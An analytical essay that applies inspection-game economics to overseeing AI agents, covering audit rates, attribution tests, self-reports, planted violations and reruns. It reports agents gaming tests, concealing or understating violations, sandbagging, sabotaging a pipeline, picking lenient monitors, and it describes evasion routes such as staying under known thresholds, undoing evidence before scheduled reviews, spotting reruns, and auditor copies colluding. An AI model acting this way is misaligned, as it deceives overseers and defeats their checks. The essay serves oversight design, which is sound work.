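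Random inspections don't help a principal who can't commit to carrying them out, because the agent can't tell whether she skipped an inspection or none was drawn. If an inspection is due on the first of the month and she doesn't come, the agent knows at once that she has stopped inspecting, and it stops making an effort. She keeps to the schedule to avoid this. The best arrangement therefore has regular inspections, which she suspends while the agent admits to a problem and pays a fine. A predictable schedule is a fairly expensive substitute for commitment, since she could spend less on inspections if she could commit to random ones.

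Whether regular, announced audits would work for an AI agent depends on whether its violations leave lasting evidence. A deleted test stays missing until someone restores it, so a review of the whole codebase on the first of each month would reveal the deletion. But if the agent could restore the file the night before and delete it again afterwards, the review would find nothing. The review could also miss a safety check that the agent skipped three weeks earlier, because skipping it may leave no trace. An overseer could combine regular reviews for lasting damage with random audits, selected by a public draw, for other violations.

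The criteria are the hardest part of an audit policy to decide. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992), the inspector announces the whole test procedure in advance, including which observations will lead to an alarm at each stage. Avenhaus and Okada write that various international safeguards systems work this way. If the timing of an alarm doesn't matter to either side, only the overall probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed violation matter, and the inspector may as well wait until the end to decide. If timing matters and inspections go on indefinitely, the relevant figures are the average time to the first alarm for a party that complies and for one that doesn't. In the running example, an agent that complies is wrongly found in violation about once every 1,580 tasks on average, while one that violates every time is caught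 after about 20.

When an overseer publishes its criteria, the agent knows what it has to do, and the overseer will find it harder to change the standard later. The agent also learns what a violation must look like to pass as an honest error. Avenhaus and Okada allow for this by judging each procedure against the most evasive plan the other side could adopt once it knows the rules. An overseer should judge its test the same way. If publication lets the agent raise the share of violations that pass as errors from 60% to 80%, the lowest audit rate that deters violations rises from 12.7% to 25.6%. Nuclear operators are less able to exploit published rules, because missing material shows up in the measurements however they take it. An AI agent writes much of the evidence itself, and some agents learn to stay just below a threshold they know.

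The overseer can publish the rules of conduct without publishing how it detects breaches. An honest agent needs only the rules, such as "Don't delete tests, and look inside a folder before emptying it." Publishing how much weight the attribution test gives to different clues would mainly help an agent trying to evade the test.

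## What it costs the overseer when violations look like errors

An overseer that never finds a violation may still be paying a good deal to prevent them. Suppose it commits to the lowest audit rate that satisfies the deterrence condition, *g*/(*F*(1 − α − β)). The agent then complies, so the overseer loses nothing to violations and pays only for audits, at *c* each. Deterrence therefore costs

*cg* / (*F*(1 − α − β))

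per task. With perfect audits the cost would be *cg*/*F*, so ambiguity multiplies it by

1 / (1 − α − β).

In the running example, the multiplier is 2.5, and deterrence takes 0.127 audits per task instead of 0.05. Over 1,000 tasks, the overseer runs 77 audits that it wouldn't need if the cause of every failure were obvious. Wrongful findings add a loss equivalent to about 6 more audits. The figures below omit this loss except where it would change a comparison.

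### How fast the cost grows

The multiplier depends mostly on *b*, the share of violations that pass as honest errors. The table varies *b* and keeps the rest of the running example fixed. Because each audit costs 1, the audit rate is also the cost per task.

| Violations that pass as honest errors (*b*) | Cost multiplier | Lowest audit rate that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 7.2% |
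| 0.6 | 2.5 | 12.7% |
| 0.8 | 5.1 | 25.6% |
| 0.9 | 10.5 | 53% |
| 0.945 | 20 | 100% |
| above 0.945 | none | no rate deters |

The number of audits needed rises slowly at first and then very steeply. One more percentage point of missed violations adds about 3 audits per 1,000 tasks when *b* is 0.6, and about 62 when it is 0.9. The multiplier can't go above *F*/*g*, which is 20 here, because the overseer can't audit more than every task. At that limit, the overseer loses 1 per task and the agent still complies. Just past that limit, the agent violates on every task, and an overseer that audits them all loses about 48 per task.

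Near the limit, a small error in estimating *b* can therefore leave the overseer unable to deter violations. An overseer whose test misses 94% of violations can deter them by auditing 91% of tasks, but if the test actually misses 95%, it can't deter them even by auditing every task. Training may also increase *b*. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates the mistakes of AI agents doing safety research among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

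The honest error rate matters much less. If a complying agent failed on 30% of its tasks instead of 5%, the multiplier would rise only from 2.5 to 2.7, as long as the attribution test still classified only a tenth of those failures as violations. Frequent honest errors cause other problems, but they do little to weaken deterrence unless the overseer punishes them.

### More audits, deeper audits, or one after the other

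The overseer can accept the weak test and audit more, or use a better test. A deep test might mean rerunning the agent's work or going through the whole log with an engineer who knows the project. Suppose it costs 5, misses only 10% of violations, and blames honest errors as often as the weak test does. The overseer could run it on every task it audits, or first check cheaply whether the task failed and investigate the cause only if it did.

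| Remedy | Audit rate | Average cost of an audit | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap test, more audits | 12.7% | 1 | 0.127 |
| Deep test on every audited task | 5.6% | 5 | 0.279 |
| Cheap check, then deep test of failures | 5.6% | 1.25 | 0.070 |

The deep test cuts the number of audits by a little more than half, but each audit costs five times as much, so the total cost rises. Most of that money is spent investigating tasks where nothing went wrong. In the two-stage audit, a complying agent triggers the deep test in only 5% of audits, so the deep test adds 0.25 to the average cost of an audit.

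The two-stage audit even compares well with strict liability, which needs no attribution test. Strict liability has a lower auditing cost, at 0.053 per task, but it produces ten times as many wrongful findings per audit. The two-stage audit has the lower total cost when each wrongful finding costs the overseer more than about 7, and in the running example each one costs 10.

This ranking depends on honest failures being fairly rare. If a complying agent failed on more than 27% of its tasks, the deep test would run so often that the cheap test with more audits would cost less. The deep test's cost matters less. At an honest error rate of 5%, the two-stage audit is better than the cheap test until the deep test costs about 25. If the deep test costs 5, it is worth using as long as it misses fewer than half of all violations.

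The ranking also assumes that the cheap check finds every failure. If an agent hides the failure itself, its task never reaches the deep test. Running the deep test on every audited task is more attractive if it would catch these hidden failures, but it costs less than the two-stage audit only when the cheap check misses about three-quarters of violations. That miss rate would be very poor for detecting a deleted test, but perhaps not for detecting a subtle flaw in a research result.

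Investigating only the failures that look suspicious and closing the rest, as many organisations would naturally do, costs more in the running example than having no second stage. The cheap test clears 60% of the violations and the deep test then clears a tenth of those that remain, so the overseer catches 36% of audited violations instead of 40%. If the two tests make independent mistakes, the cost per task rises from 0.127 to 0.143. Wrongful findings per audit fall tenfold, but this is worthwhile only if each one costs the overseer more than about 28. An overseer that cares mainly about deterrence should apply the deep test to the failures that look innocent.

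Some experimental evidence supports starting with a check that uses little compute. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested such a check, a gate that decides whether to start a full audit by a language model. In two simulated systems of several agents, with ten attacks and ten harmless runs each, the gate made it possible to detect the harmful actions with over 80% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Most of the saving came from the harmless runs, where the gate started a full audit only once in one system and never in the other. The saving is close to the 75% in the table and has the same cause. But the harmless runs contained no legitimate operations that looked dangerous, so they were an easy test for the gate.

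An overseer could also combine several cheap tests. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a design for personal AI agents that run for long periods, divides an audit budget among checks according to how much detection each one buys. If check *k* catches a violation with probability *s*ₖ, and the checks miss independently, at least one of them catches it with probability

1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)…

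Under this design, the overseer buys checks in descending order of −log(1 − *s*ₖ) divided by cost. The cheap test scores 0.51 and the deep test 0.46, so the cheap test is slightly better value. Five independent cheap tests would cost the same as one deep test and catch 92% of violations.

Five cheap tests are rarely independent. Running the same test again usually repeats its mistake, and different tests may all rely on the same misleading log. The formula also leaves out false alarms. If each of the five tests independently flagged a random tenth of honest errors as violations, together they would flag about 41% of them.

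Collecting more audit results can't fully make up for a violation being hard to detect, because waiting for them delays the penalty. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) gives an example in which an overseer collects a block of *n* results and restricts the agent if any of them is bad. The agent can commit either of two violations. Each result misses the harder-to-detect one with probability 3/5 and the easier one with probability 4/15. A longer block is more likely to expose either, but the restriction comes only at the end of the block, and an agent may care less about later losses. If the agent gives each period 90% of the weight of the one before, no block length deters the harder-to-detect violation once the gain exceeds 57% of what the agent loses from the restriction. For the easier one, a block of two results deters a gain of up to 75% of that loss, and longer blocks deter less.

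### An agent that can conceal

So far *b* has been a property of the test, but an agent may be able to raise it. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?*, analyse when random audits deter such an agent. They also warn about audit rules that an agent can anticipate. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, draw on that work to predict that agents will cluster just below the threshold that triggers an audit, as taxpayers cluster where tax rates change. They trained small language models under a rule that audited any answer one scoring model rated much higher than another did. They found a small excess of answers just below the threshold, which they call a first sign of evasion.

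Random audits have no cut-off for an agent to stay below, but the agent must not know in advance when they will happen. In *Blindfold*, Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) simulated an agent that learned of each audit before acting. It attempted violations in 79% of episodes, and the audits recorded none.

Even a secret draw may not deter an agent that can disguise what it does. In the running example, suppose the agent can pay a cost *s* to conceal a violation, which raises the chance that the attribution test clears it from 60% to 90%. The cost could be extra steps that sometimes go wrong and lower its score. A concealed violation brings the agent only *g* − *s*, so the overseer deters it if

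*pF*(1 − α − 0.9) ≥ *g* − *s*.

If concealment costs the agent nothing, the lowest audit rate that deters violations is 53%, as in the first table. If it costs half the gain, the rate is 26%. Once it costs more than about three-quarters of the gain, the agent no longer benefits from concealment, and the original 12.7% is enough again. An overseer can therefore save money by making concealment harder, even without improving its test.

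Raising the audit rate can reduce the number of violations the overseer finds if the new rate is still too low to deter concealed violations. Suppose concealing a violation lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5. At an audit rate of 8%, the agent does best to violate openly, with an average payoff of 0.36. At 13%, open violations no longer benefit the agent, so it switches to concealed ones, which have an average payoff of 0.24. It violates on every task at both rates. Over 1,000 tasks, the overseer makes 50 more audits at the higher rate, but the number of findings falls from 32 to 13.

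Raising the penalty pushes the agent toward concealment just as raising the audit rate does, because the agent responds to the product of the two. However, doubling the penalty halves the audit rate needed to deter concealed violations, to 13%. The perverse effect occurs when the overseer raises either one, but not by enough to deter concealed violations.

Agents may also hide what they can do. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study how to set incentives for AI agents whose preferences and abilities are both unknown. They assume that an agent can hide an ability, for example by sandbagging, but can't fake one. From this they derive a version of the revelation principle, a standard result in economics that lets a designer consider only schemes in which agents report truthfully and do as they are told.

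This one-sidedness helps an overseer because a capable agent can fail on purpose, but a weak agent can't succeed by pretending. Suppose a capable agent gains 1 by appearing weak. The overseer can make sandbagging unprofitable by rewarding success with slightly more than 1. Concealed violations have no such easy remedy, because a compliant agent can't prove its compliance by doing something that a violating agent couldn't also do on another occasion.

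### When more monitoring only adds work

Agents can respond to a penalty by changing the violation slightly and starting again. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model this as a dynamic inspection game between a regulator and a firm. The regulator commits to a detection technology. The firm decides whether to do something harmful and, if the regulator detects and sanctions it, whether to pay for a redesign. The redesigned violation does the same kind of harm, but the regulator has to detect it again.

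The model caps sanctions and has three equilibria. The firm may comply from the start. It may cause harm until the regulator recognises the conduct and then stop, which Jin and colleagues call "harm until recognition". Or it may redesign after every sanction indefinitely. Better monitoring can end this cycle, but only if the regulator's investment crosses a threshold.

A much simpler game with invented numbers shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose a firm gains 1 for each period of harmful conduct, pays a fine of 10 whenever the regulator detects it, and can redesign the conduct for 5. If the chance of detection in each period is *λ*, the regulator detects a new version after 1/*λ* periods on average. A redesign is worthwhile if 1/*λ* is more than 15, the cost of the redesign plus the next fine. The first version needs no redesign, so it is worthwhile if 1/*λ* is more than 10.

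| Chance of detection per period | What the firm does | Cases per 1,000 periods | Periods of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | redesigns after every fine | 20 | 1,000 |
| 6% | redesigns after every fine | 60 | 1,000 |
| 8% | stops after the first fine | 1 | about 12 |
| 12% | complies | 0 | 0 |

Raising the chance of detection from 2% to 6% triples the regulator's caseload and prevents no harm. The firm pays more fines, but each new version still earns more than it costs. A further increase to 8% nearly eliminates both the harm and the cases. If the regulator judged its monitoring by the number of violations it found, the 6% policy would look like the best of the four.

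This result depends on the upper limit on sanctions. With a fine of 60, the firm would comply even at a 2% chance of detection. If AI tools cut the cost of redesign from 5 to 1, a firm facing an 8% chance of detection would go back to redesigning, and the regulator would need to raise that chance above 9% to stop it. Jin and colleagues likewise find that the threshold rises when the firm can use AI to make redesign cheaper.

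The law article *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* separates detecting conduct from recognising what it is, and argues that enforcement depends on how fast an agency learns new patterns. It is mainly about competition law but applies the same reasoning to phishing, automated phone calls and investment scams. Auditors of AI agents face much the same two steps. They may find a missing test within a day but take months to recognise it as part of a new way of gaming the score.

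Redesign can take very little effort for an agent in training, because its attempts vary at random and the variants the overseer doesn't yet recognise score higher. An overseer that penalises violations one pattern at a time could stay in the upper half of the table for a long while. But unlike the regulator, it can retrain the agent, which may remove what the variants have in common. If so, the agent won't move on to another variant.

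### When reviewers can't keep up

Congestion gets worse if people have to confirm what an automatic monitor flags. Jin and colleagues find that when review capacity is limited, the monitor's false positive rate matters as much as how intensively it looks for violations. Suppose agents complete 10,000 tasks a week and break a rule in 100 of them, and reviewers have time to check 100 flagged tasks, which they pick at random.

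| Monitor | Violations flagged | Compliant tasks flagged | Violations that reviewers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 80% of violations, 2% of compliant tasks | 80 | 198 | 29 |
| More sensitive: 95% and 6% | 95 | 594 | 14 |
| More precise: 80% and 0.5% | 80 | 50 | 62 |

The more sensitive monitor finds more violations but raises so many false alarms that reviewers see half as many violations as before. The more precise monitor doubles the number reviewers see without finding any more violations. Reviewers who could sort the flags by how suspicious they are would do better than those picking at random, but that sorting also depends on precision.

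People who use AI agents are already familiar with the shortage of reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who have to go through intermediate steps that agents produce faster than anyone can meaningfully review. In the running example, a team that can do 127 audits a day can oversee 1,000 tasks. If the agents start completing 5,000 tasks a day, the same team can audit only 2.5% of them, which is too few to deter violations across all the tasks. The team could deter violations on a fifth of the tasks by auditing only those, but the rest would go unaudited.

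Two-stage audits help a great deal if software can do the first stage. When the agent complies, only about 3 failures per 1,000 tasks reach the deep test. Even if each deep test takes a person five times as long as an ordinary audit, the same team could cover nine times as many tasks as before.

This workload is low only while the agent complies. If the agent began to violate on every task, the number of failures needing a deep test would rise from about 3 to 56 per 1,000 tasks. Suppose the reviewers can test only 10 per 1,000 tasks and leave the rest untested. Once the agent violates on more than about 14% of tasks, they can't keep up, and the chance of a penalty becomes too low to deter violations. Violations become profitable, training makes them more common, and the backlog grows. The same audit policy can therefore work indefinitely with a well-behaved agent but fail after a temporary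 rise in violations, such as one caused by an update.

Hiring enough reviewers for the worst case would be expensive, since most of them would usually have nothing to do. The overseer could instead announce that it will penalise any failure that nobody has had time to review, which is in effect strict liability during a backlog. Deterrence would then get stronger as the backlog grew, though honest agents would receive some undeserved penalties.

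### Verification when the work itself is cheap

Economists have begun to treat checking as the limit on what AI can contribute. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly if at all, because it depends on human time and on how long it takes to see whether something worked. They expect a widening gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check.

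Catalini and colleagues argue that companies first adopted AI where its output was easy to check. Chat, images and short pieces of code were early successes because a person can judge them in seconds. People can't judge longer and riskier jobs that quickly.

Ambiguity adds proportionally more to the cost of a task that is cheap to carry out, even if the amount it adds stays the same. In the running example, deterrence costs 0.127, which adds about 1% to a task that costs 10. When the task costs 0.1, deterrence accounts for more than half of the total, and at *b* = 0.9 for more than four-fifths. The legal analysis *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that oversight can become costly enough to undermine the main selling point of agents, their ability to work on their own. If an agent saves its user 0.5 per task, deterrence uses up a quarter of the saving when *b* is 0.6 and all of it when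 *b* is 0.9.

Catalini and colleagues also argue that companies will rationally deploy agents without checking them, because they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. The running example suggests this happens only under fairly special conditions. Deterrence costs 0.133 per task, including false alarms, and an unaudited agent causes a loss of 50 on every task. A company that bore even 1% of that loss would choose to audit.

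But in the example, every task tempts the agent to break the rules. Suppose only one in a hundred does, and the overseer can't tell which. It still has to audit every task at the same rate, but the average loss from not auditing falls to 0.5 per task. The company then audits only if it bears more than 27% of the loss. Private and public interests are therefore most likely to diverge when temptations are rare and nobody can identify them beforehand, which may well be the normal situation.

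*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) focuses on the person who checks the AI's work. A worker can do a task alone, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and verify the result with more or less effort. The first checks catch obvious errors with little effort. Deeper checks require redoing the calculation, comparing it with outside sources or asking an expert, and each further step takes more effort than the last. The worker chooses the option that suits them best, while their institution mainly sees the outcome.

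Small differences in checking ability can abruptly change a worker's behaviour. In the paper's illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. If doing the task takes the worker 1 unit of effort, a worker slightly below a certain level of checking ability does everything alone, while one slightly above it delegates everything and checks enough to catch about 35% of the errors.

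If doing the task lowers the worker's payoff by 2 instead, a worker who is poor at checking delegates everything and checks nothing. The worker gains 0.6 because the saved effort outweighs the additional failures, but the institution's payoff falls from 6.9 to 4.9. This happens even though nobody is lazy or overconfident and the AI system isn't breaking any rules. An organisation that announces an audit rate but lets reviewers decide how much effort to put in could end up with audits that check nothing, and its *b* would be much higher than it believed.

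Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good reviewers to shrink. People learn to judge work by first doing simpler versions of it, and companies are automating those junior jobs. Meanwhile, senior experts record their judgement in data that trains their replacements. The paper warns that using AI to check AI, the obvious remedy, creates false confidence when both systems have the same blind spots.

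Their argument probably relies too much on humans continuing to do the verification. On the sabotage benchmark described earlier, the best AI auditor beat the human ones, though it was only about as accurate as the running example's cheap test. An AI auditor whose mistakes differ from those of the agent it checks would lower the cost of deterrence. Adding more copies of the same auditor makes audits cheaper but does not reduce *b*.

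The cost is proportional to *g*, so it could also fall if agents had less to gain from violations. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that most people dislike work and need some supervision, whereas designers could in principle give AI agents rewards that leave them no reason to shirk, which would make monitoring unnecessary. However, they compare specifying a reward to writing a contract, which can never cover every situation, and conclude that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". A developer that believed it had reduced *g* to zero would still have to audit some tasks to check.

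## Self-reports, planted tests and repeat runs

Audits would take less work if the overseer had better evidence about why tasks fail. The overseer can ask the agent, which may be able to explain what went wrong. The overseer can also test its auditors on failures whose cause it already knows, or rerun the agent on a failed task.

### What a report should cost

Many laws offer a lower penalty to people who report their own offences. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) explain how this can save money without weakening deterrence. Suppose an authority examines people with probability *p* and fines offenders *s*. An offender who stays silent expects to lose *ps*. If the authority charges *ps* to anyone who comes forward, offending costs the same as before, so the same people offend. But they now report it, and the authority no longer has to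 examine them.

An AI agent also has honest errors to report, and it could report a violation as one of them. Suppose the overseer charges *r* for any reported failure, and imposes the full penalty *F* for any unreported failure it finds, as under strict liability. An agent that violates and reports it gets *g* − *r*. An agent that complies and reports its honest errors loses ε*r* on average. Compliance is at least as good if −ε*r* ≥ *g* − *r*, which gives

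*r* ≥ *g*/(1 − ε) = 1/0.95 = 1.053.

If the penalty for a reported failure were lower than this, the agent could violate a rule, call it a mistake and still gain. Reporting must also be no worse for the agent than staying silent, so the reporting penalty *r* can be at most *pF*. Both conditions can hold only if the audit rate is at least 5.3%, the same minimum as under strict liability. At a 6% audit rate, any reporting penalty between 1.053 and 1.2 works. If the rate falls to 5%, the average penalty for silence is only 1, and the agent learns in training to hide its errors.

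Honest agents don't benefit, because their total penalty is the same as under strict liability. Over 1,000 tasks, they are penalized 1.053 for each of 50 errors, or 0.053 per task. Under strict liability, they are penalized 20 for between two and three of those errors. The burden is lighter only if an accident gives the agent the same clean result as a violation. A penalty of 1 is then enough, and it only cancels the agent's gain.

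The overseer benefits from reports mainly because it can repair errors immediately. Under strict liability, 47 of the 50 errors would go unnoticed. If each of them cost the overseer just 2, reports would be worth about 95 per 1,000 tasks, nearly twice the total cost of auditing. Kaplow and Shavell mention early repair only in a footnote, with the example of a toxic spill.

Reports also reduce audits from 53 to 50 per 1,000 tasks, because the overseer chooses tasks to audit only from those without a report. If a complying agent failed on 30% of its tasks, reports would reduce audits from 71 to 50. The number of audits is 50 in both cases because *p*(1 − ε) equals *g*/*F*, the audit rate needed when every cause is obvious. But handling reports also takes time. By Kaplow and Shavell's formula, the saved audits alone justify the scheme here only if handling a report takes less than about 6% as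 long as an audit.

The scheme works badly if the overseer is lenient about unreported failures. Suppose the overseer audits 12.7% of tasks and penalizes an unreported failure only if the attribution test classifies it as a violation. The test classifies only a tenth of honest errors that way, so the agent's expected penalty for not reporting one is 0.25. The charge for reporting it is 1.053, so the agent stays silent. If the overseer lowers the charge to 0.25, the agent can break the rule, report the failure as an honest error and still gain 0.75.

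An agent may also admit to something less serious than what it did. Kaplow and Shavell's solution is to audit people most often when they report nothing, less often when they admit to a lesser offence, and never when they admit to the worst offences. If the penalty were 1.053 for admitting a violation and 0.5 for admitting an honest error, the overseer would audit 5.3% of tasks without a report and 2.8% of reported errors. This solution assumes that an audit reveals the true cause, which the attribution test often fails to do.

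A penalty can't make an agent report an error it hasn't noticed. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that doesn't know a chemical it uses is regulated. If an agent notices only half of its honest errors, the other half go unreported and unrepaired, so the overseer can't treat an unreported failure as proof of a violation. If the agent also breaks rules on 2% of tasks and never reports it, an unreported failure has a 45% chance of being a violation, compared with 29% if the agent reports nothing at all.

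### How often agents admit faults

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports that agents had written during real programming work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, 69% overstated the agent's success. Some of these were probably errors the agent hadn't noticed. One agent told a user that its change would create some missing database tables. The same error messages came back, and the agent didn't discover that its code had discarded every database command until the user complained.

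When an agent does know what it did, asking can get it to disclose much more than it volunteers. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude models programming tasks with tests that no correct solution could pass, so any model that passed had cheated. The models cheated 55 times, always by making the program fit the faulty test. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 accounted for 52 of these cases and mentioned the cheating in none of them before Ghosh asked for a final report. When he asked, the models disclosed it in all 55 cases. Anthropic describes a similar case in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged a research pipeline by replacing some of its data with zeros, and admitted it only when asked directly.

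An agent may also describe a violation without treating it as a fault. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and examined 681 runs in which agents exploited them. In 59% of the runs, the agent named the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. But in 43% of all runs, it named the shortcut and presented it as a success.

In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four models a tool for reporting their own misbehaviour to an AI or human monitor while they worked. The misbehaviour included letting a planted hint sway an answer and tailoring advice to a user's age. A separate AI judge decided which cases deserved a report. When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of them. When the models had to use the monitoring tools at least once, the figure rose to 87%. When their evaluation depended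 on using the tools, they made 147 reports for every 100 cases that deserved one.

The additional reports were all about minor faults, and the models never reported a case as highly serious. One model reported a serious case as minor, which is the partial confession that Kaplow and Shavell's audits are meant to prevent. The models also preferred whichever monitor seemed most lenient. When they could choose between junior, senior and lead human reviewers, they sent almost no reports to the lead reviewers. Golchin and Wetter interpret the low reporting rates as unwillingness, but some faults may have gone unreported because the model did not realise that a hint had swayed it.

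### Training agents to admit faults

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to train a model to confess. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one, the model answered a school-level question and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct, and in half of them the answer was wrong. They then gave the model longer tasks with an objective they told it to keep secret, such as getting a student's email address while tutoring.

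When Li and colleagues asked about secret objectives, the original model always denied having one. The trained model nearly always admitted having one, and falsely confessed at most 1% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secret objectives it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. It still pursued the secret objectives about as successfully as before. These objectives came from written instructions, and a model may be less able to describe a habit it picked up in training.

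Another of their experiments suggests why this training wouldn't uncover unnoticed errors. They collected hard questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same answer. Training the model to disown those answers removed most of its honesty about secret objectives, and training it to stand by them restored much of that honesty. The model seems to learn to report what it believes, so it would stand by a mistake it hadn't noticed.

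The training also makes the model less accurate. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that a model trained in a similar way got wrong 48% of the factual questions that the original had answered correctly. Using the model's own mistakes as training examples reduced this to 11%, but its honesty then carried over much less well to other situations. An overseer could avoid the loss of accuracy by leaving the agent unchanged and training a separate copy to answer questions about the agent's work. Li and colleagues found that such a copy detected secret objectives slightly less well and recovered fewer of the details.

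More general honesty training can also help. Anthropic researchers report in *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* that it raised models' honesty in their tests from 27% to 65%. But none of these experiments penalized a model for admitting a fault, so they can't show whether agents would keep reporting faults under a penalty of 1.053.

### Measuring the test's errors

The running example simply assumes values for *a* and *b*. An overseer can measure them by planting failures of known cause among the cases its auditors review. If the auditors clear 60% of *n* planted violations, the 95% margin of error for *b* is

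1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / *n*),

which falls to 0.1 when *n* is about 92. The true *b* could then be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, and to be safe the overseer would have to audit 16.9% of tasks. With 369 planted violations, the margin is 0.05 and the safe rate is 14.5%. If each planted case costs as much as an audit, the additional 277 pay for themselves after about 11,000 tasks. An overseer that expects to update the agent sooner might do better to audit more.

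Planted honest errors matter more for how honest agents are treated than for the audit rate. The audit rate depends mostly on *b*, while doubling *a* roughly doubles the wrongful burden on honest agents.

Impossible tasks are a convenient source of known violations because the agent produces them itself. In Ghosh's experiment, an AI judge caught all 55 cheats, so its *b* for cheats of this kind is probably below about 5%. The judge also flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, but this doesn't measure *a* because those runs had succeeded, and an honest failure would probably look more suspicious.

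Violations that the overseer invents may be easier to catch than real ones. Ghosh also scripted 140 cheats, many of them disguised, and checked them with a set of fixed rules. The rules missed the cheats that scrambled the test values with a hash function, but only one other. They missed 28 of the 55 cheats that the models devised themselves. An overseer that relied on the scripted cases would have greatly overestimated how well its rules catch real cheats.

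Another option is to train a model to misbehave and use it as a test case, but it is hard to know what the training has produced. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, found that models trained to lie often fail a basic requirement, that they verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. A detector that clears such a model may therefore be right. Error rates measured on one kind of lie may also not hold for another. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that detectors trained on known lies were barely better at detecting new kinds of lie than models that had only received instructions.

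### Keeping the auditor honest

Planted violations can also give auditors a reason to look carefully. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, imagines a restaurant owner, Ann, who pays Bob to check every night whether the cash in the till matches the bills. A flat wage gives him no reason to count, and if she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one without counting. Ann therefore sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't, so he has to count the money to be sure of his wage. American airport security similarly superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' screens.

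In Rahman's formal model, the employer occasionally asks a worker to shirk and checks whether the monitor notices. Suppose an auditor values the effort of a careful audit at 1 unit of pay, 2% of its cases are planted violations, and the agent complies on the rest. The overseer pays 1.02 for each compliant task the auditor correctly clears and 50 for each planted violation it catches. An auditor that clears everything without looking earns an average of 1 per case. A careful auditor earns 2, or 1 after subtracting its effort, so the two do equally well. Slightly higher payments would make careful work the better choice.

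Planting bugs gives an auditor something to find even when the agent always complies. Agarwal and colleagues trained an auditor that ended up passing 99.7% of programs. Planted bugs might have given it more reason to keep inspecting.

With the running example's test, a careful auditor catches four in ten planted violations, while an auditor that clears everything catches none. Six planted violations are enough to tell the two apart fairly reliably, because a careful auditor would miss all six less than 5% of the time.

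Payments have to grow as planted violations become rarer. If only one case in 1,000 were planted, the overseer would have to pay 1,000 for each one caught. Rahman also points out that the worker could tell the monitor about the employer's secret request, and then neither would need to put in any effort. Two copies of one AI model might do this using a sign that both recognise. The overseer could reduce the risk by writing the planted cases itself, as long as the auditor can't tell them from ordinary work.

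Adding a second auditor to watch the first doesn't remove the danger of collusion. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) studies chains of monitors in which any two neighbours can strike a deal to avoid punishment. If rewards and punishments are limited and the monitors have no ethical motives, monitoring fails however long the chain is.

### Running the task again

An overseer can restore the files an agent started with and give the same task to a copy that doesn't remember the first attempt. Random slips seldom happen again, but violations caused by a disposition to break the rule or by a lack of ability usually do.

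Suppose an agent commits 20 violations and makes 49 honest errors across 1,000 audited tasks. Three-fifths of the honest errors are random slips, which recur in 5% of reruns. The rest come from a lack of ability or a misleading instruction. These errors and the violations both recur in 90% of reruns. The overseer reruns each failed task three times.

| Cause of the failure | Failures | Failures that recur at least twice |
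|---|---|---|
| Random slip | 29 | fewer than 1 |
| Lack of ability or misleading instruction | 20 | 19 |
| Violation | 20 | 19 |

The reruns clear nearly all the slips and, on average, fewer than one violation. The remaining failures are about as likely to be violations as honest errors.

If the overseer penalised every failure that recurred at least twice, it would penalise 97% of audited violations and 39% of honest errors. The lowest audit rate that deters violations would be 5.3%, with a wrongful burden of 0.021. Only failed tasks need reruns, so even if each rerun cost as much as an audit, the total cost would be 0.060 per task, less than half the cost with the original attribution test.

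These figures depend on the agent repeating its violations when a task is rerun. If it violates only one time in five on the same task, 90% of violations pass as honest errors after the reruns, and the lowest audit rate that deters violations rises to 59%. Penalties based on reruns would also push training toward occasional violations, which are the most likely to escape punishment. An agent that could recognise a rerun might comply only during it.

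An honest error can recur every time, as with the hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, so the overseer has to change something between runs to tell inability from a violation. Ghosh also gave Sonnet 30 of his tasks in their original, solvable form, and it solved 29, so it could usually write a correct program. When he added an instruction not to write special cases for tests, its cheats on the same 60 impossible tasks fell from 22 to 1. Most of the cheats were therefore neither random slips nor signs of inability. But they could still have been honest errors if the model hadn't realised that special cases were forbidden.

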